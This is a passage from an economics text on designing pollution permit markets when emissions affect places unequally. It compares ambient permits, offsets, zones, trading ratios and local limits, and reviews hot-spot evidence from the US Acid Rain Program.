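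Suppose the regulator gives each plant 60 licenses. The town's air is then at its limit of 72, and the hamlet's is at 54, 6 below its limit. The cheapest plan would raise the hamlet to its limit, but the nondegradation condition doesn't allow that. If A emits one more ton, B has to cut eight to hold the hamlet at 54, so A saves 400 dollars and B spends more than 9,600. If B emits one more ton, A has to cut five to hold the town at 72, so B saves 1,200 dollars and A spends more than 2,000. No trade saves money overall, so the total cost stays at 32,000 dollars instead of falling to 31,101.

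Montgomery's remedy was to start with licenses that put every receptor exactly at its limit. With two plants and two receptors, one pair of emissions, 67.7 and 58.5 tons, does this. Krupnick and colleagues point out that with a third receptor there will usually be no such pair, just as a third line usually misses the point where two others cross. The regulator would then have to work out the cheapest plan itself before issuing the licenses, which would leave little need for a market.

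In *Marketable Permits for the Prevention of Environmental Deterioration*, McGartland and Oates (1985) identify another flaw. A license carries the pollution pattern of the firm that first held it, and a buyer cannot split that pattern up. Their example has three plants with ten licenses each. The first plant pollutes only one receptor, the third pollutes only another, and the middle plant pollutes both, always by 20 units per ton. Each receptor has a limit of 400. Suppose the cheapest plan is for the middle plant to stop emitting and the other two to emit 20 tons each, which meets both limits. The other two plants then each need all ten of the middle plant's licenses. When one of them buys a license, it also gets the right to pollute at a receptor its smoke never reaches, and the plant that needs that right goes without it. So the market can miss the cheapest plan even when the starting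 licenses satisfy the condition Montgomery thought was enough. This does not affect his proof for ambient permits.

### Pollution offsets

Krupnick and colleagues propose dropping the nondegradation condition. Under their pollution offset, firms hold permits in tons and may make any deal that keeps every receptor within its limit. Starting from 60 tons each, A could pay B to cut another 1.5 tons and then emit 7.7 tons more. The town would stay at 72, the hamlet would rise to its limit of 60, and the cost would fall to 31,101 dollars. Each deal would be checked with a computer model of how the pollution spreads before the regulator approved it.

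They argue in two steps that this reaches the cheapest plan from any starting point. First, any source that can emit more without breaking the limit at any receptor will do so, because it then spends less on control. Second, once the limits block all such increases, any plan other than the cheapest leaves a deal that would benefit all the firms involved, so firms keep making deals until they reach the cheapest plan.

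The offset requires fewer transactions than ambient permits. If ten sources have to change their emissions, they need at most 45 two-party deals under the offset, one for each pair, but could need 405 with ambient permits and nine receptors. The offset also lets the regulator check the air everywhere on its map, whereas ambient permits create a market for each chosen receptor, and the permit holders would object if anyone moved the receptor.

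Firms may not reach the cheapest plan, even though no profitable trades would remain once they did. Krupnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any set of prices would support this plan, and Tietenberg cites later work, including his own, which concluded that ordinary permit markets were unlikely to sustain it. One reason is free riding, which McGartland had described. In the three-plant example, if the first plant pays the middle one to cut its emissions, pollution falls at both receptors and the third plant can emit more without paying, so the first and third plants would each rather wait for the other to pay.

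McGartland and Oates also object to the offset on principle, because it treats air cleaner than the standard as free capacity for polluters, as if pollution did no harm until it reached the limit. Congress had already passed rules in 1977 against significant deterioration in areas with clean air. McGartland and Oates propose a modified offset, in which the limit at each receptor is the official standard or the concentration before trading began, whichever is lower. Atkinson and Tietenberg had earlier suggested another variant, the nondegradation offset, in which a trade may not break any standard or raise total emissions. Despite its name, it permits trades that Montgomery's nondegradation condition forbids, because it lets air that is cleaner than the standard get worse.

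The table shows where the two plants end up if they make every profitable trade. The regulator may start them at 60 tons each, or at 70 tons for A and 40 for B, a split that is harsh on B.

| Rule | A trade may not | Cost after trading from 60 / 60 ($32,000 before) | Cost after trading from 70 / 40 ($58,500 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery's emission licenses | raise the concentration at any receptor | $32,000 | $58,339 |
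| Modified offset | push any receptor above its standard or its starting concentration, whichever is lower | $32,000 | $58,339 |
| Nondegradation offset | push any receptor above its standard, or raise total emissions | $32,000 | $34,875 |
| Pollution offset | push any receptor above its standard | $31,101 | $31,101 |

The modified offset is expensive from the harsh start because it holds the town's air at 54, while the other two offsets let it rise to 72. People in the town might think the cleaner air is worth 27,000 dollars, and the theory gives no reason to think they are wrong.

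Montgomery's rule and the modified offset give the same figures here only because there are two plants. With more plants, an early trade may leave the air at some receptor cleaner than it was at the start. The modified offset lets later trades use up that improvement, while Montgomery's rule prevents this by tightening the limits after every trade. McGartland and Oates expected such a rule to paralyze the market, because a plant could buy only from plants whose smoke reached every place its own did.

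They compared the offsets in a model of over 400 sources of airborne particles in Baltimore, with the standard set at the level of the city's dirtiest spot, 98 micrograms per cubic meter. The existing rules cost 112.9 million dollars a year, the modified offset 46.3 million and the pollution offset 27.1 million. The modified offset therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible saving without making the air dirtier anywhere. The pollution offset more than doubled emissions, from about 23,000 to 49,000 tons a year, and raised concentrations at some receptors by as much as 10 micrograms, though much of the added pollution landed in Chesapeake Bay or the Atlantic. Under a stricter standard of 85, the gap between the two offsets narrowed, with the modified offset costing 76.6 million and the pollution offset 61.4 million. Even distant sources then had to make large cuts, which cleaned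 the air in places that already met the standard.

Tietenberg also reports a study of St. Louis that he and Atkinson published in 1984. From two of three starting points, the nondegradation offset cost less than 10 percent more than ambient permits. The modified offset cost more and led to higher emissions. Neither city's result shows which rule is best elsewhere, because the extra cost depends heavily on the limits that sources face before they trade.

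### How much one-for-one trading costs in simulations

Few regulators have tried these alternatives, so most evidence on the cost of ignoring location comes from simulations. The table uses the studies Tietenberg collected in 1995 and gives the cost of meeting air-quality standards as a multiple of the least cost. The last column is the product of two ratios he reports.

| Place and pollutant | One-for-one emission permits | Rules without trading |
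|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, sulfates | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| St. Louis, particles, limit of 60 | 1.67 | 10.0 |
| Baltimore, particles | 1.88 | 4.7 |
| Cleveland, sulfur dioxide | 1.91 | 1.5 |
| Lower Delaware Valley, particles | 1.97 | 21.9 |
| Lower Delaware Valley, sulfur dioxide | 2.13 | 1.8 |
| Four Corners region, sulfur dioxide | 2.50 | 4.3 |
| St. Louis, particles, limit of 40 | 4.51 | 6.0 |
| Baltimore, nitrogen dioxide | 8.64 | 6.0 |
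| Chicago, nitrogen dioxide | 33.9 | 14.2 |

Command-and-control rules were cheaper than emission permits in four of the ten rows. The standard argument for trading would not predict this, because it holds total emissions fixed. Here the policies must reach the same air quality, and some may have to cut emissions much more than others to reach it.

The two plants show both effects. Under a cap of 120 tons, trading saves 8,000 dollars, but getting the town's air back down to 72 takes another 40 tons of cuts, which cost 30,000 dollars. Most of those cuts fall on plant A, which barely affects the town. Tietenberg calls this the over-control of distant sources. It is worst where a few large sources are clustered near the dirtiest receptor, because the high permit price needed to clean them up also applies to every other source in the region. Emission permits do much better where sources are spread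 out. A stricter standard can also make them less cost-effective. In St. Louis, tightening the limit from 60 to 40 micrograms raised their cost from 1.67 to 4.51 times the minimum.

Atkinson found that ambient permits met the local standard in Cleveland for $83.0 million a year, compared with $123.5 million for proportional rules and $158.2 million for emission permits. Each total includes $56 million in fixed costs because he assumed that all 25 sources had to install scrubbers. Ambient permits removed only 21 percent of the sulfur dioxide, compared with 80 percent for emission permits.

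Ambient permits gave power stations with tall stacks little reason to cut emissions, and their smoke came down in other states and in Canada. The region's contribution to sulfate pollution elsewhere was nearly four times as high under ambient permits as under emission permits. Adding Atkinson's limit on long-range pollution, set at half the uncontrolled contribution, raised the cost of ambient permits to 112.9 million dollars. Emission permits already met the limit at no extra cost. Some of the apparent waste in one-for-one trading therefore protects places that the model left out.

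The simulations also assume that the regulator picks the right cap for emission permits, which makes those permits look better than they would be in practice. But the least-cost figures assume perfect trading in every receptor's market at no expense. The simulations describe costs at one moment, so they leave out the reward for finding cheaper ways to cut pollution, which Tietenberg suspects may be the largest benefit of trading over time.

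### Why regulators have not used ambient permits

Ambient permits are appealing in theory, but no working air program was ever based on them. Tietenberg blames the number of transactions. A plant would need permits for every receptor its smoke reached, and if its equipment removed several pollutants at once, it would have to negotiate in all of those markets. It might even buy in one market while selling in another. American law was also an obstacle. Atkinson and Tietenberg note that courts had read the Clean Air Act as ruling out strategies that met the air-quality standards but let emissions grow, and much of the savings from ambient permits comes from letting distant sources emit more.

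Practice still seems to differ from theory. The American sulfur program, RECLAIM, Santiago's particle permits and Europe's carbon market all base permits on what sources release. More recent proposals for pollutants that cause hot spots also keep a single market in emission permits, but vary the number of permits a source must hold per ton according to the damage its emissions do.

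## Zones, trading ratios and local limits

A regulator who can't run a separate market for every receptor can still steer pollution away from the town with cruder tools. The regulator can make permits valid only within a zone, let a permit cover fewer tons in one place than in another, or leave the permit market as it is and add a separate limit to protect the town's air. These designs require different information and fail in different ways.

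### Zones

Sources can trade zonal permits one for one within a zone but not across its boundary. If all the sources in a zone have similar transfer coefficients, trades between them barely change air quality anywhere, and the zone's cap limits how much pollution the zone sends out. Plant B, just upwind of the town, could no longer buy permits from plant A if the two were in different zones.

The drawback of this protection is that the regulator has to choose a cap for each zone instead of one for the region. Under one-for-one trading, the market determines how much each plant cuts. With zones, the market determines only how cuts are divided within each zone, and the regulator determines how they are divided between zones. To keep the total cost of the cuts low, the regulator needs the cost data that trading was supposed to make unnecessary.

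Suppose A and B are in separate zones and the town's limit is 72 parts per billion. The cheapest division gives A 74.3 tons and B 57.1, the same as under ambient permits, and the cuts cost 30,857 dollars. A regulator who knew only that A could cut emissions more cheaply might give A 20 tons and B 68. The town would still be at 72 parts per billion, but the cuts would cost 47,360 dollars.

Tietenberg reports simulations of several rules of thumb for dividing the cap among zones, such as cutting every zone by the same percentage or cutting most where the nearest receptor was most polluted. All of them cost far more than the cheapest plan, and none was clearly better than the others. Even a division that was right at first would go out of date as firms opened, closed and moved.

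Most simulations of zones skip this problem by assuming that the regulator divides the cap perfectly, in which case smaller zones always cost less. Roach and colleagues studied sulfur dioxide in the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. They estimated in 1981 that treating the whole region as one zone would cost three to four times as much as giving a separate zone to each airshed, an area whose sources share the same body of air. Tietenberg takes a lower figure from the same study, putting the single zone at 2.5 times the least cost. The two figures must come from different cases, because no set of zones can cost less than the cheapest plan, but the single zone is very expensive in both.

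Zones save less inside a city. McGartland found in 1984 that halving the extra cost of one-for-one permits took at least three zones, and possibly six. For particles in Baltimore that extra cost was 88 percent, so even with perfectly drawn zones, control would cost about 44 percent more than necessary.

If the regulator can't divide the cap well, one big market may be the better choice. Berck, Helfand and Kim (1999), in *Spatial variation in benefits and costs*, worked out when. If every zone's cap already balances the benefits and costs of cuts there, opening the boundaries can only do harm. But suppose the regulator knows nothing about the differences between zones and requires the same cut from every firm. Keeping trade inside the zones then gains, per firm,

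*W*/*c* + (*b* − *c*)*V*/(2*c*²).

Here *c* is how fast the cost of cutting one more ton rises as a firm cuts more, and *b* is how fast the benefit of cutting one more ton falls. *V* is the variance between zones in how expensive cuts are. *W* is the covariance between how expensive cuts are in a zone and their benefit there.

If harm is proportional to pollution, *b* is zero and the formula becomes (*W* − *V*/2)/*c*. When two zones are the same size and cuts cost 400 dollars a ton more in one than in the other, the zones are worth having only if a ton cut in the expensive zone prevents at least 200 dollars more harm. Plant B, which has high costs and is upwind of the town, is the kind of source that justifies a boundary.

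### Tall stacks and small markets

Even a well-drawn zone can contain a hot spot. Tietenberg cites two simulation studies in which hot spots were severe with very small zones, and traces them mainly to differences in stack height. *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, a 2007 draft by Muller and Mendelsohn, uses a computer model to estimate the harm from one more ton of pollution at each of nearly 10,000 American sources. In the model, one ton of sulfur dioxide released at ground level in New York City did as much harm as eight tons from a power plant there with a 495-foot stack. If both sources were in one zone and the ground-level source bought permits from the power plant, each ton traded would do eight times as much harm.

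Tietenberg's answer is to divide zones by the height at which pollution is released as well as by area, which makes each zone smaller. Zones also need to be smaller because harm can differ widely between nearby places. In the same draft, a ton of fine particles released at ground level did $23,000 of harm in Chicago and $5,200 in Kankakee County, 35 miles away.

Small zones have few traders. With one plant in each zone, as with A and B, no plant can trade with another and the zonal cap is a command-and-control limit. With three or four plants, one might hold most of the permits and refuse to sell to a competitor. The loss may still be tolerable, because a good part of the saving may be available within each plant. Tietenberg describes a 1989 study of American utilities by the consultancy ICF, which found that trading among the smokestacks of a single plant would save 30 to 60 percent of the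 cost of new sulfur rules. Trading with other utilities in the same state would cut costs by a further 20 percent, and trading between states by another 15.

Pure zones are rare in practice, but rules that allow sales in only one direction are more common. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, a new factory in an area with too much ozone had to buy reductions from existing sources in an area where ozone was at least as bad. In the northeastern states, where ozone drifts up the coast from Washington toward Maine, the seller's emissions also had to have contributed to bad air in the buyer's area. Trades could cover long distances if the seller was upwind. Later federal rules were blunter. According to Holland and Yates (2014), in *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets*, the EPA's attempts to modify the sulfur program dealt with location mainly by banning trades across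 regions.

### Five tons for one

Trading ratios keep a single market but make a permit worth different amounts in different places. The ratio is the number of tons a seller must give up for each extra ton the buyer emits. A ton from B adds five times as much pollution to the town's air as a ton from A, so B must buy five tons from A for each extra ton it emits, while A may emit five extra tons for each ton B gives up. Neither trade changes the amount of pollution in the town's air.

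The regulator can do this without supervising each deal. For each ton emitted, it can require B to hold one permit and A to hold a fifth of a permit. With 72 permits, this is the same market as ambient permits for the town alone, and it reaches the same cheapest plan.

Actual trading ratios have often had little to do with where the pollution goes. The San Francisco Bay Area's air district, for example, based them on the distance between buyer and seller. A factory that needed to offset new emissions had to buy 1.1 tons for each ton if the seller was less than 2 miles away, 1.2 tons if it was between 2 and 15 miles away, and 2 tons if it was farther. The table shows the result of each rule when the two plants are 20 miles apart and start at 60 tons each.

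| Rule | Tons B buys from A per extra ton | Tons A buys from B per extra ton | A / B emits after trading | Town's concentration | Cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | none | none | 60 / 60 | 72 | $32,000 |
| One for one | 1 | 1 | 40 / 80 | 88 | $24,000 |
| Bay Area distance ratio | 2 | 2 | 48.6 / 65.7 | 75.4 | $30,857 |
| Ratio of transfer coefficients | 5 | 0.2 | 74.3 / 57.1 | 72 | $30,857 |

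The last two rows happen to have equal costs, but the distance ratio leaves the town with dirtier air. The ratio is too lenient when B buys, because cutting two tons at A doesn't make up for one more ton at B. It is too strict when A buys, because cutting one ton at B helps the town as much as cutting five at A. It does lower total emissions, from 120 tons to 114.3, which may be why officials liked it. Tietenberg says that such ratios in effect create small trading zones, and he cites work by the economist Robert Hahn that describes the practice as common but misguided.

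A ratio based on transfer coefficients protects only one place. Under the five-to-one ratio, A emits more and pushes the hamlet near A above its limit, as happened with ambient permits for the town alone. The hamlet needs a different ratio, but a separate ratio for every receptor would bring back the full set of ambient permits. To use a single ratio, the regulator has to add up the effects at all the receptors, and the natural unit for that sum is harm.

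### Ratios based on damage

Suppose a ton from B does *D*ᵦ dollars of harm in total, a ton from A does *D*ₐ, and the ratio for B's purchases from A is *D*ᵦ/*D*ₐ. Then any trade reduces the harm from A's emissions by as much as it increases the harm from B's. The permits cap total harm, and trading leads firms to the cheapest way to stay under that cap.

The regulator can also use the damage figures to set the cap. If source *i* must hold *r*ᵢ permits per ton at price *p*, it cuts emissions until its marginal cost equals *r*ᵢ*p*. When every *r*ᵢ is proportional to the damage per ton, the regulator can in principle issue the number of permits that makes *r*ᵢ*p* equal to that damage. Each source then cuts until the cost of removing the last ton equals the damage that ton would have done.

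Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated the damage figures for the United States. Their model starts from all reported emissions in 2002, adds one ton of one pollutant at one source, and estimates how it spreads, who breathes it, and how much extra death and illness results. The change in national damage is the harm from that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources. The damage total also includes harm to crops, timber, materials and views, but deaths make up most of it.

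A 2010 article for the Cato Institute gave the median harm from a ton of sulfur dioxide as $970, but the harm varied widely by location. It would take a cut of 50 tons in Klamath County, in rural Oregon, to make up for one ton emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City. For fine particles, the largest ratios between places were about 170 to 1.

The dollar estimates of damage depend heavily on the value placed on a human life. The main estimates use about 2 million dollars for a middle-aged worker and less for the elderly, while the EPA used about 6 million for everyone. In the 2007 draft, switching to the EPA's approach raised damages sharply but barely changed the ratios for fine particles, which depend mostly on wind and population. Setting the ratios therefore requires less agreement on the value of a life than setting the cap does. In the draft's tests of four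 sources, the harm from each additional ton stayed almost constant from the first ton to the ten-thousandth, so a source's ratio would not have to change every time it traded.

The 2009 article estimated that damage-based ratios in the sulfur dioxide program would be worth 310 to 940 million dollars a year, and that a better cap and covering more sources could be worth many times that. The draft estimated that the right cap for 660 generating units was 40 to 70 percent below the 7.75 million tons they emitted in 2002. Moving to that cap with one-for-one trading was worth 1.8 to 3.3 billion dollars a year, and the ratios added only about 100 million. Muller and Mendelsohn (2012) updated the mortality rates in a corrigendum to *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, so the exact dollar amounts are somewhat uncertain.

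Damage-based ratios make city air cleaner and push emissions toward the countryside. Muller and Mendelsohn think rural air would still be far cleaner than city air. They suggest keeping the existing air-quality standards, in effect a local limit on top of the ratios, to stop emissions from moving to places that already violate those standards.

In a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Fraas and Lutter (2012) object that the damage estimates are not ready for use in regulation. The 2009 article found that an extra ton of nitrogen oxides does negative harm in many populous counties. This can happen because fresh nitrogen oxides destroy some of the ozone in city air, even though they help to form ozone farther downwind. A trading ratio based on a negative figure makes no sense, since a plant would have to hold fewer than zero permits and so would earn money by polluting. The negative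 figure also holds only for small changes. A large enough cut can lower ozone in the same city where a small one raises it, and this kind of non-convexity can make prices lead to the wrong outcome. In a 2012 reply under the same title, Muller and Mendelsohn called this an important point and discussed how to treat such sources and how statistical uncertainty affects the ratios. Sulfur dioxide and fine particles seem much better suited to the method.

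### Ratios when nobody knows the costs

The 2007 simulation left out cost surprises. It inferred each generating unit's costs from the 2002 permit price of 175 dollars, then simulated trading with those same costs. Regulators, however, set the rules years before firms learn what the cuts will cost. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, the published version of their earlier paper, show that damage-based ratios are generally not the best in that situation.

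The example has two sources. A ton from source 1 does 10 dollars of harm, and a ton from source 2 does 12. Source 1's marginal abatement cost when it emits *e* tons is 20 − *e*. Source 2's is equally likely to be 15 − *e* or 25 − *e*, and the regulator has to set the permits and the trading ratio before learning which.

If the regulator could wait until it knew source 2's costs, each source would cut emissions until cutting the last ton cost as much as the harm that ton would cause. Source 1 would emit 10 tons either way, and source 2 would emit 3 tons if its costs were low and 13 if they were high. Total harm should be 136 dollars when source 2's costs are low and 256 dollars when they are high. No permit system in the table comes close to that range. The last column shows the average loss, in cleanup costs and harm combined, compared with the best outcome.

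| Rule | Permits per ton, source 1 / source 2 | Total harm if source 2's costs are low / high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-based ratio | 0.92 / 1.10 | $196 / $196 | $7.38 |
| One for one | 1 / 1 | $193 / $203 | $7.25 |
| Best ratio | 0.96 / 1.04 | $194 / $199 | $7.06 |

The damage-based ratio does worst because it fixes total harm in advance, even though harm should be higher if cuts turn out to be expensive. One-for-one trading lets harm rise a little in that case, because source 2 is both the more harmful source and the one with the unexpected costs. The best ratio is a compromise that gives source 2 easier terms than its damage alone would justify, so that total harm can rise when source 2's cuts are most expensive.

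Holland and Yates give a rule for setting trading ratios when harm depends on a weighted sum of emissions. A source should need fewer permits per ton than its damage suggests if its emissions tend to rise with the permit price, and more if they tend to fall. If marginal costs are linear and the sources' cost surprises are independent, damage-based ratios are best only when the variance of each source's cost surprise, divided by the slope of its marginal cost, is the same for every source. To find the best ratios, the regulator has to estimate how uncertain each source's costs are as well as their expected level.

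Unequal trading ratios can help with carbon dioxide too, even though one-for-one trades do no extra climate damage. If China's costs are the most uncertain, for example, it can be worth asking China for slightly fewer permits per ton. In a simulated market among the industries of China, Europe, the United States and South and Southeast Asia, the best ratios reduced the loss from cost surprises by 0.1 to 5 percent when every region's costs were equally uncertain. When only China's costs were uncertain, they reduced it by up to 22 percent, or about 2 billion dollars a year. Even that gain is modest compared with the total cleanup costs and damage in that case, about 315 billion dollars.

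In *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, published in final form in 2019, Fowlie and Muller (2013) used data from a major American trading program for nitrogen oxides to estimate what permits based on each source's damage would have achieved. They expected a gain in principle but estimated a loss compared with the one-for-one market that the government ran. Their explanation is that cuts cost more than expected. That fits the example, since a cap on total harm that suits cheap cuts is too strict when cuts are expensive.

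They also found that charging each source a price based on its damage would have done better than issuing permits on the same basis. In the example, a tax of 10 dollars a ton on source 1 and 12 on source 2 would make both emit the right amount whether costs were high or low, because the harm from a ton doesn't change. But the regulator wouldn't know total emissions in advance. A tax also loses its advantage over permits where harm rises steeply with concentration, as it might in a town where pollution is already close to a dangerous level.

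Adjusting ratios for cost surprises makes sense only if the law allows pollution to vary. Rabotyagov, Feng and Kling (2006), in *Optimal Design of Permit Markets with an Ex Ante Pollution Target*, distinguish a target that must be met every time from one that must be met on average. If the target must be met every time, the ratio has to match the transfer coefficients. Suppose plant A needed only 0.15 permits per ton instead of 0.2. With 72 permits in the market, the town's concentration would be 72 plus 0.05 for every ton A emitted, so it would exceed the limit by an amount the regulator could not predict.

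In the second case, the regulator can do better by using cost information, and the best number of permits may differ from the pollution target. Rabotyagov and colleagues point out that many American standards are averages over a year or a period of hours. This gives less flexibility than it seems to, because a yearly average must stay under the limit even in a year when cuts are expensive.

Any system of ratios also deliberately treats firms differently, so each firm has a reason to lobby for a better ratio. The European carbon market covers over 12,000 sources, and Holland and Yates doubt that regulators could set a ratio for each. They suggest about 50 groups, but sources within a group can differ, which would bring back some of the problems of zones. Ratios also become outdated as factories and people move. Tietenberg adds that early trades at a given ratio can rule out better trades later.

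### Local limits

The last design, which Tietenberg calls regulatory tiering, keeps one-for-one trading but adds local limits. A plant must hold enough permits to cover the tons it emits and must also obey local air-quality rules, however many permits it holds. The American sulfur program worked this way.

Take the cap of 120 tons again, and suppose the town's standard is 80 parts per billion. If B emits *x* tons, A can emit at most 120 − *x*, so the town's concentration is at most

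0.2(120 − *x*) + *x* = 24 + 0.8*x*.

This stays within 80 as long as *x* is no more than 70. The regulator can therefore limit B to 70 tons and let the two plants trade as they like within that limit. B then buys 10 permits from A instead of 20. The cuts cost 26,000 dollars, compared with 24,000 under free trading and 32,000 under equal cuts. To set this limit, the regulator needs the cap and the transfer coefficients but no cost data.

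A plan designed only to meet the town's standard would cost less, 21,429 dollars, but total emissions would rise to about 143 tons. The more expensive plan emits 23 tons less, which people far from the town may value.

Where the local limit applies, it doesn't adjust to costs. If B's costs doubled, B would still have to cut 30 tons, and the last ton would cost it 1,800 dollars, while A could cut another for about 500. If the town's standard were 72, B could buy no permits, so A and B would make equal cuts at a cost of 32,000 dollars. A local limit strict enough to stop every trade has the same result as command-and-control regulation but adds paperwork.

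A limit can also be too loose. Under the standard of 80, trading may legally raise the town's concentration from 72 to 80. When there are many plants, a limit on each plant protects the town less than a limit on the town's concentration. If the cap were large enough, ten sources like B could each obey a 70-ton limit and together still push the town above its standard. The regulator then has to divide the pollution the standard allows among them or check how each permit purchase would affect the town's air, as with pollution offsets.

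Places without a limit, including some far downwind of a tall stack, get no protection. New York State and other litigants sued the EPA in 1993 to make it limit how much sulfur emitted under purchased permits could fall on sensitive areas such as the Adirondacks.

Tietenberg still recommends a basic market in emission permits, with separate action against the particular trades that cause problems, over a rigid system of zones. He says this was the most common choice among policy makers. One advantage is that a badly placed local limit affects only the few sources near it, while an error in a zonal cap or trading ratio distorts many trades.

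### Choosing a design

The table starts with the simplest case. A regulator can combine designs, for example by adding local limits to damage-based ratios.

| Facts | Design | What the regulator must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ton from any source adds about the same at each place | One-for-one permits | The right total | Co-pollutants create hot spots |
| Sources form a few clusters, each with many firms and similar stacks | Zonal permits | How to divide the cap, which depends on firms' costs | A bad division wastes money; one firm dominates a zone |
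| The wind carries pollution mostly one way | Permits that trade in one direction only | Wind patterns; where the air is worst | Few firms can find a partner |
| One place matters, and its limit must always hold | Ratios equal to the ratio of transfer coefficients | The coefficients for that place | Air gets worse in places the ratio ignores |
| The goal is low total harm, and cleanup costs are fairly predictable | Damage-based ratios | Harm per ton from every source | Total harm is fixed at the wrong level; thinly populated places get dirtier |
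| Harm per ton is steady and well measured, but costs are hard to predict | A tax on each source equal to its harm per ton | Harm per ton from every source | Total emissions are uncertain |
| The total matters most, and a few known places are at risk | One-for-one permits with local limits | The worst concentration trading could cause in those places | Places without a limit get no protection |
| Several places are near their limits, and few sources want to trade | Pollution offsets, with approval for each deal | A model of how pollution spreads, run for each deal | Slow approvals; firms wait for others to pay |

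## Checking for hot spots: the Acid Rain Program

Most researchers who looked for hot spots under the American sulfur dioxide program found none. Others estimated that its trades had caused hundreds of extra deaths in a single year. Both findings hold up fairly well because the two groups compared the program with different baselines.

### A national market on top of local limits

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes its two phases. From 1995 to 1999, the program covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi River. (A generating unit is a boiler and the turbine it drives, and a power station often has several.) In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the country, under a cap of 8.95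 million tons of SO2 a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

The government gave nearly all the permits away. A unit's share depended on how much fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987, measured by heat content in British thermal units (Btu). For each million Btu of that fuel, a unit received enough permits to emit 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide in the first phase and 1.2 pounds in the second. A unit that had burned 20 trillion Btu a year therefore got 25,000 permits a year in the first phase and 12,000 a year in the second, which began in 2000. Utilities could bank unused permits for later years but could not borrow permits from future years. They saved so many in the first phase that emissions did not come down to the cap until 2007.

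Any unit could buy allowances from any other, however far away. An early version of the bill would have split the country into two trading zones, divided roughly by the Mississippi. *The Effects of Trading and Banking in the SO2 Allowance Market* (Burtraw and Mansur, 1999) explains that Congress left the boundary out to enlarge the market and save more money.

The local limits that stayed in force came from the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required states to keep their air within national standards. States did this partly by limiting what each power station could emit. Utilities had responded to the standards by building more than 400 tall stacks, many over 500 feet high, and the gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind. The local limits made a hot spot right beside a power station unlikely, but they had helped create the long-range pollution that Congress now wanted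 to reduce.

### What the models predicted

Economists expected the dirtiest plants to make the largest cuts under trading, because a ton is usually cheapest to remove there. A scrubber, which washes sulfur out of the exhaust, is expensive to build however much sulfur it catches. If one costs $30 million a year, removing 100,000 tons a year costs $300 per ton, while removing 20,000 costs $1,500 per ton. Many of the dirtiest plants were in the Midwest, upwind of the lakes and forests that Congress wanted to protect, so models run beforehand predicted that most of the cuts would come in the Midwest and East.

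Burtraw and Mansur describe two government studies that estimated how trading would affect where sulfur landed. In 1991, a federal research program on acid rain assumed that trading would lead the 120 plants with the highest emission rates, out of 250 large plants, to make disproportionately large cuts. Under that assumption, the amount of sulfur landing on most of the East, including New York, stayed the same or fell slightly. The program did not use a model of costs to predict which plants would cut. In 1995, the EPA projected that trading would change the amount of sulfur landing on any area in 2010 by less than 10 percent, and usually by much less, with slight increases in most areas.

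Both forecasts measured sulfur reaching the ground because Congress was worried about lakes and forests. In the decade after the law passed, evidence grew quickly that fine particles from sulfur dioxide kill people. Schmalensee and Stavins report benefits of 59 to 116 billion dollars a year, against costs of 0.5 to 2 billion, and more than 95 percent of the benefits come from better health. The forecasts therefore left out receptors that mattered more than the ones they included. A ton of sulfur dioxide from one power station may add little to an Adirondack lake but a lot to the air in Baltimore, so a trade that does the lake no harm can still harm the city.

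### Where emissions fell

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity by then. The cuts also came early. Burtraw and Swift (1996), in *A New Standard of Performance*, report that first-phase plants emitted 5.3 million tons in 1995, when their permits allowed 8.7 million.

Swift, in *How Environmental Laws Work* (2001), checked whether trading had concentrated the remaining pollution. In virtually every state, plants emitted less over the first phase than their permits allowed. The EPA traced the permits that units used to offset emissions from 1995 to 1998 and found that 81 percent came from the same state as the unit that used them, and that net trade between regions made up only 3 percent. Among the twenty largest plants, the biggest emitters had cut the most. Swift concluded that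 trading had shifted emissions very little and, if anything, had slightly reduced hot spots.

This is good evidence about the late 1990s, but the result is mostly due to how little the plants relied on trading. Unrelated companies and brokers exchanged 30.8 million permits in the first phase, yet units used only 3.5 million to emit more than their own allocations. Those 3.5 million covered 13 percent of total emissions, and most came from another unit of the same company. Utilities had reasons not to trade with other companies. State regulators usually made them pass any profit from a sale on to their customers, and since the permits had been free, the first seller owed tax on the whole price. The first phase also covered hardly any plants in the West, so few permits could move from there to the East. Even a trade within one state could worsen the air near the buyer, since plant A in empty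 country and plant B upwind of the town could easily be in the same state.

*The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, a critique Moore published in 2004, cites a consultancy's report that 252 of 600 power stations had increased their emissions by 2001 and that emissions had risen in 16 states, while the national total fell by about 5 million tons. The report attributed 4,800 to 5,600 early deaths in 2001 to the increases. People near those plants had reason to complain, but the figures do not isolate the effect of trading. A plant might emit more because it generated more electricity, and Moore points out that the program allowed emissions to grow in the West. The death estimate also leaves out the lives saved near plants that cut their emissions.

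### Why the dirtiest plants cut the most

Swift's finding about the largest plants depended on where cheap low-sulfur coal was. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana has low-sulfur coal that is cheap to mine, but it is far from the Midwest's old power stations. Congress deregulated the railroads in 1976 and 1980 for reasons unrelated to the environment, and the price of shipping this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions from the units the program would later cover were already falling from 1985. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to cheaper rail transport and two thirds to the program. Of the 263 units, 52 percent complied mainly by switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it in, and they made 59 percent of the cuts.

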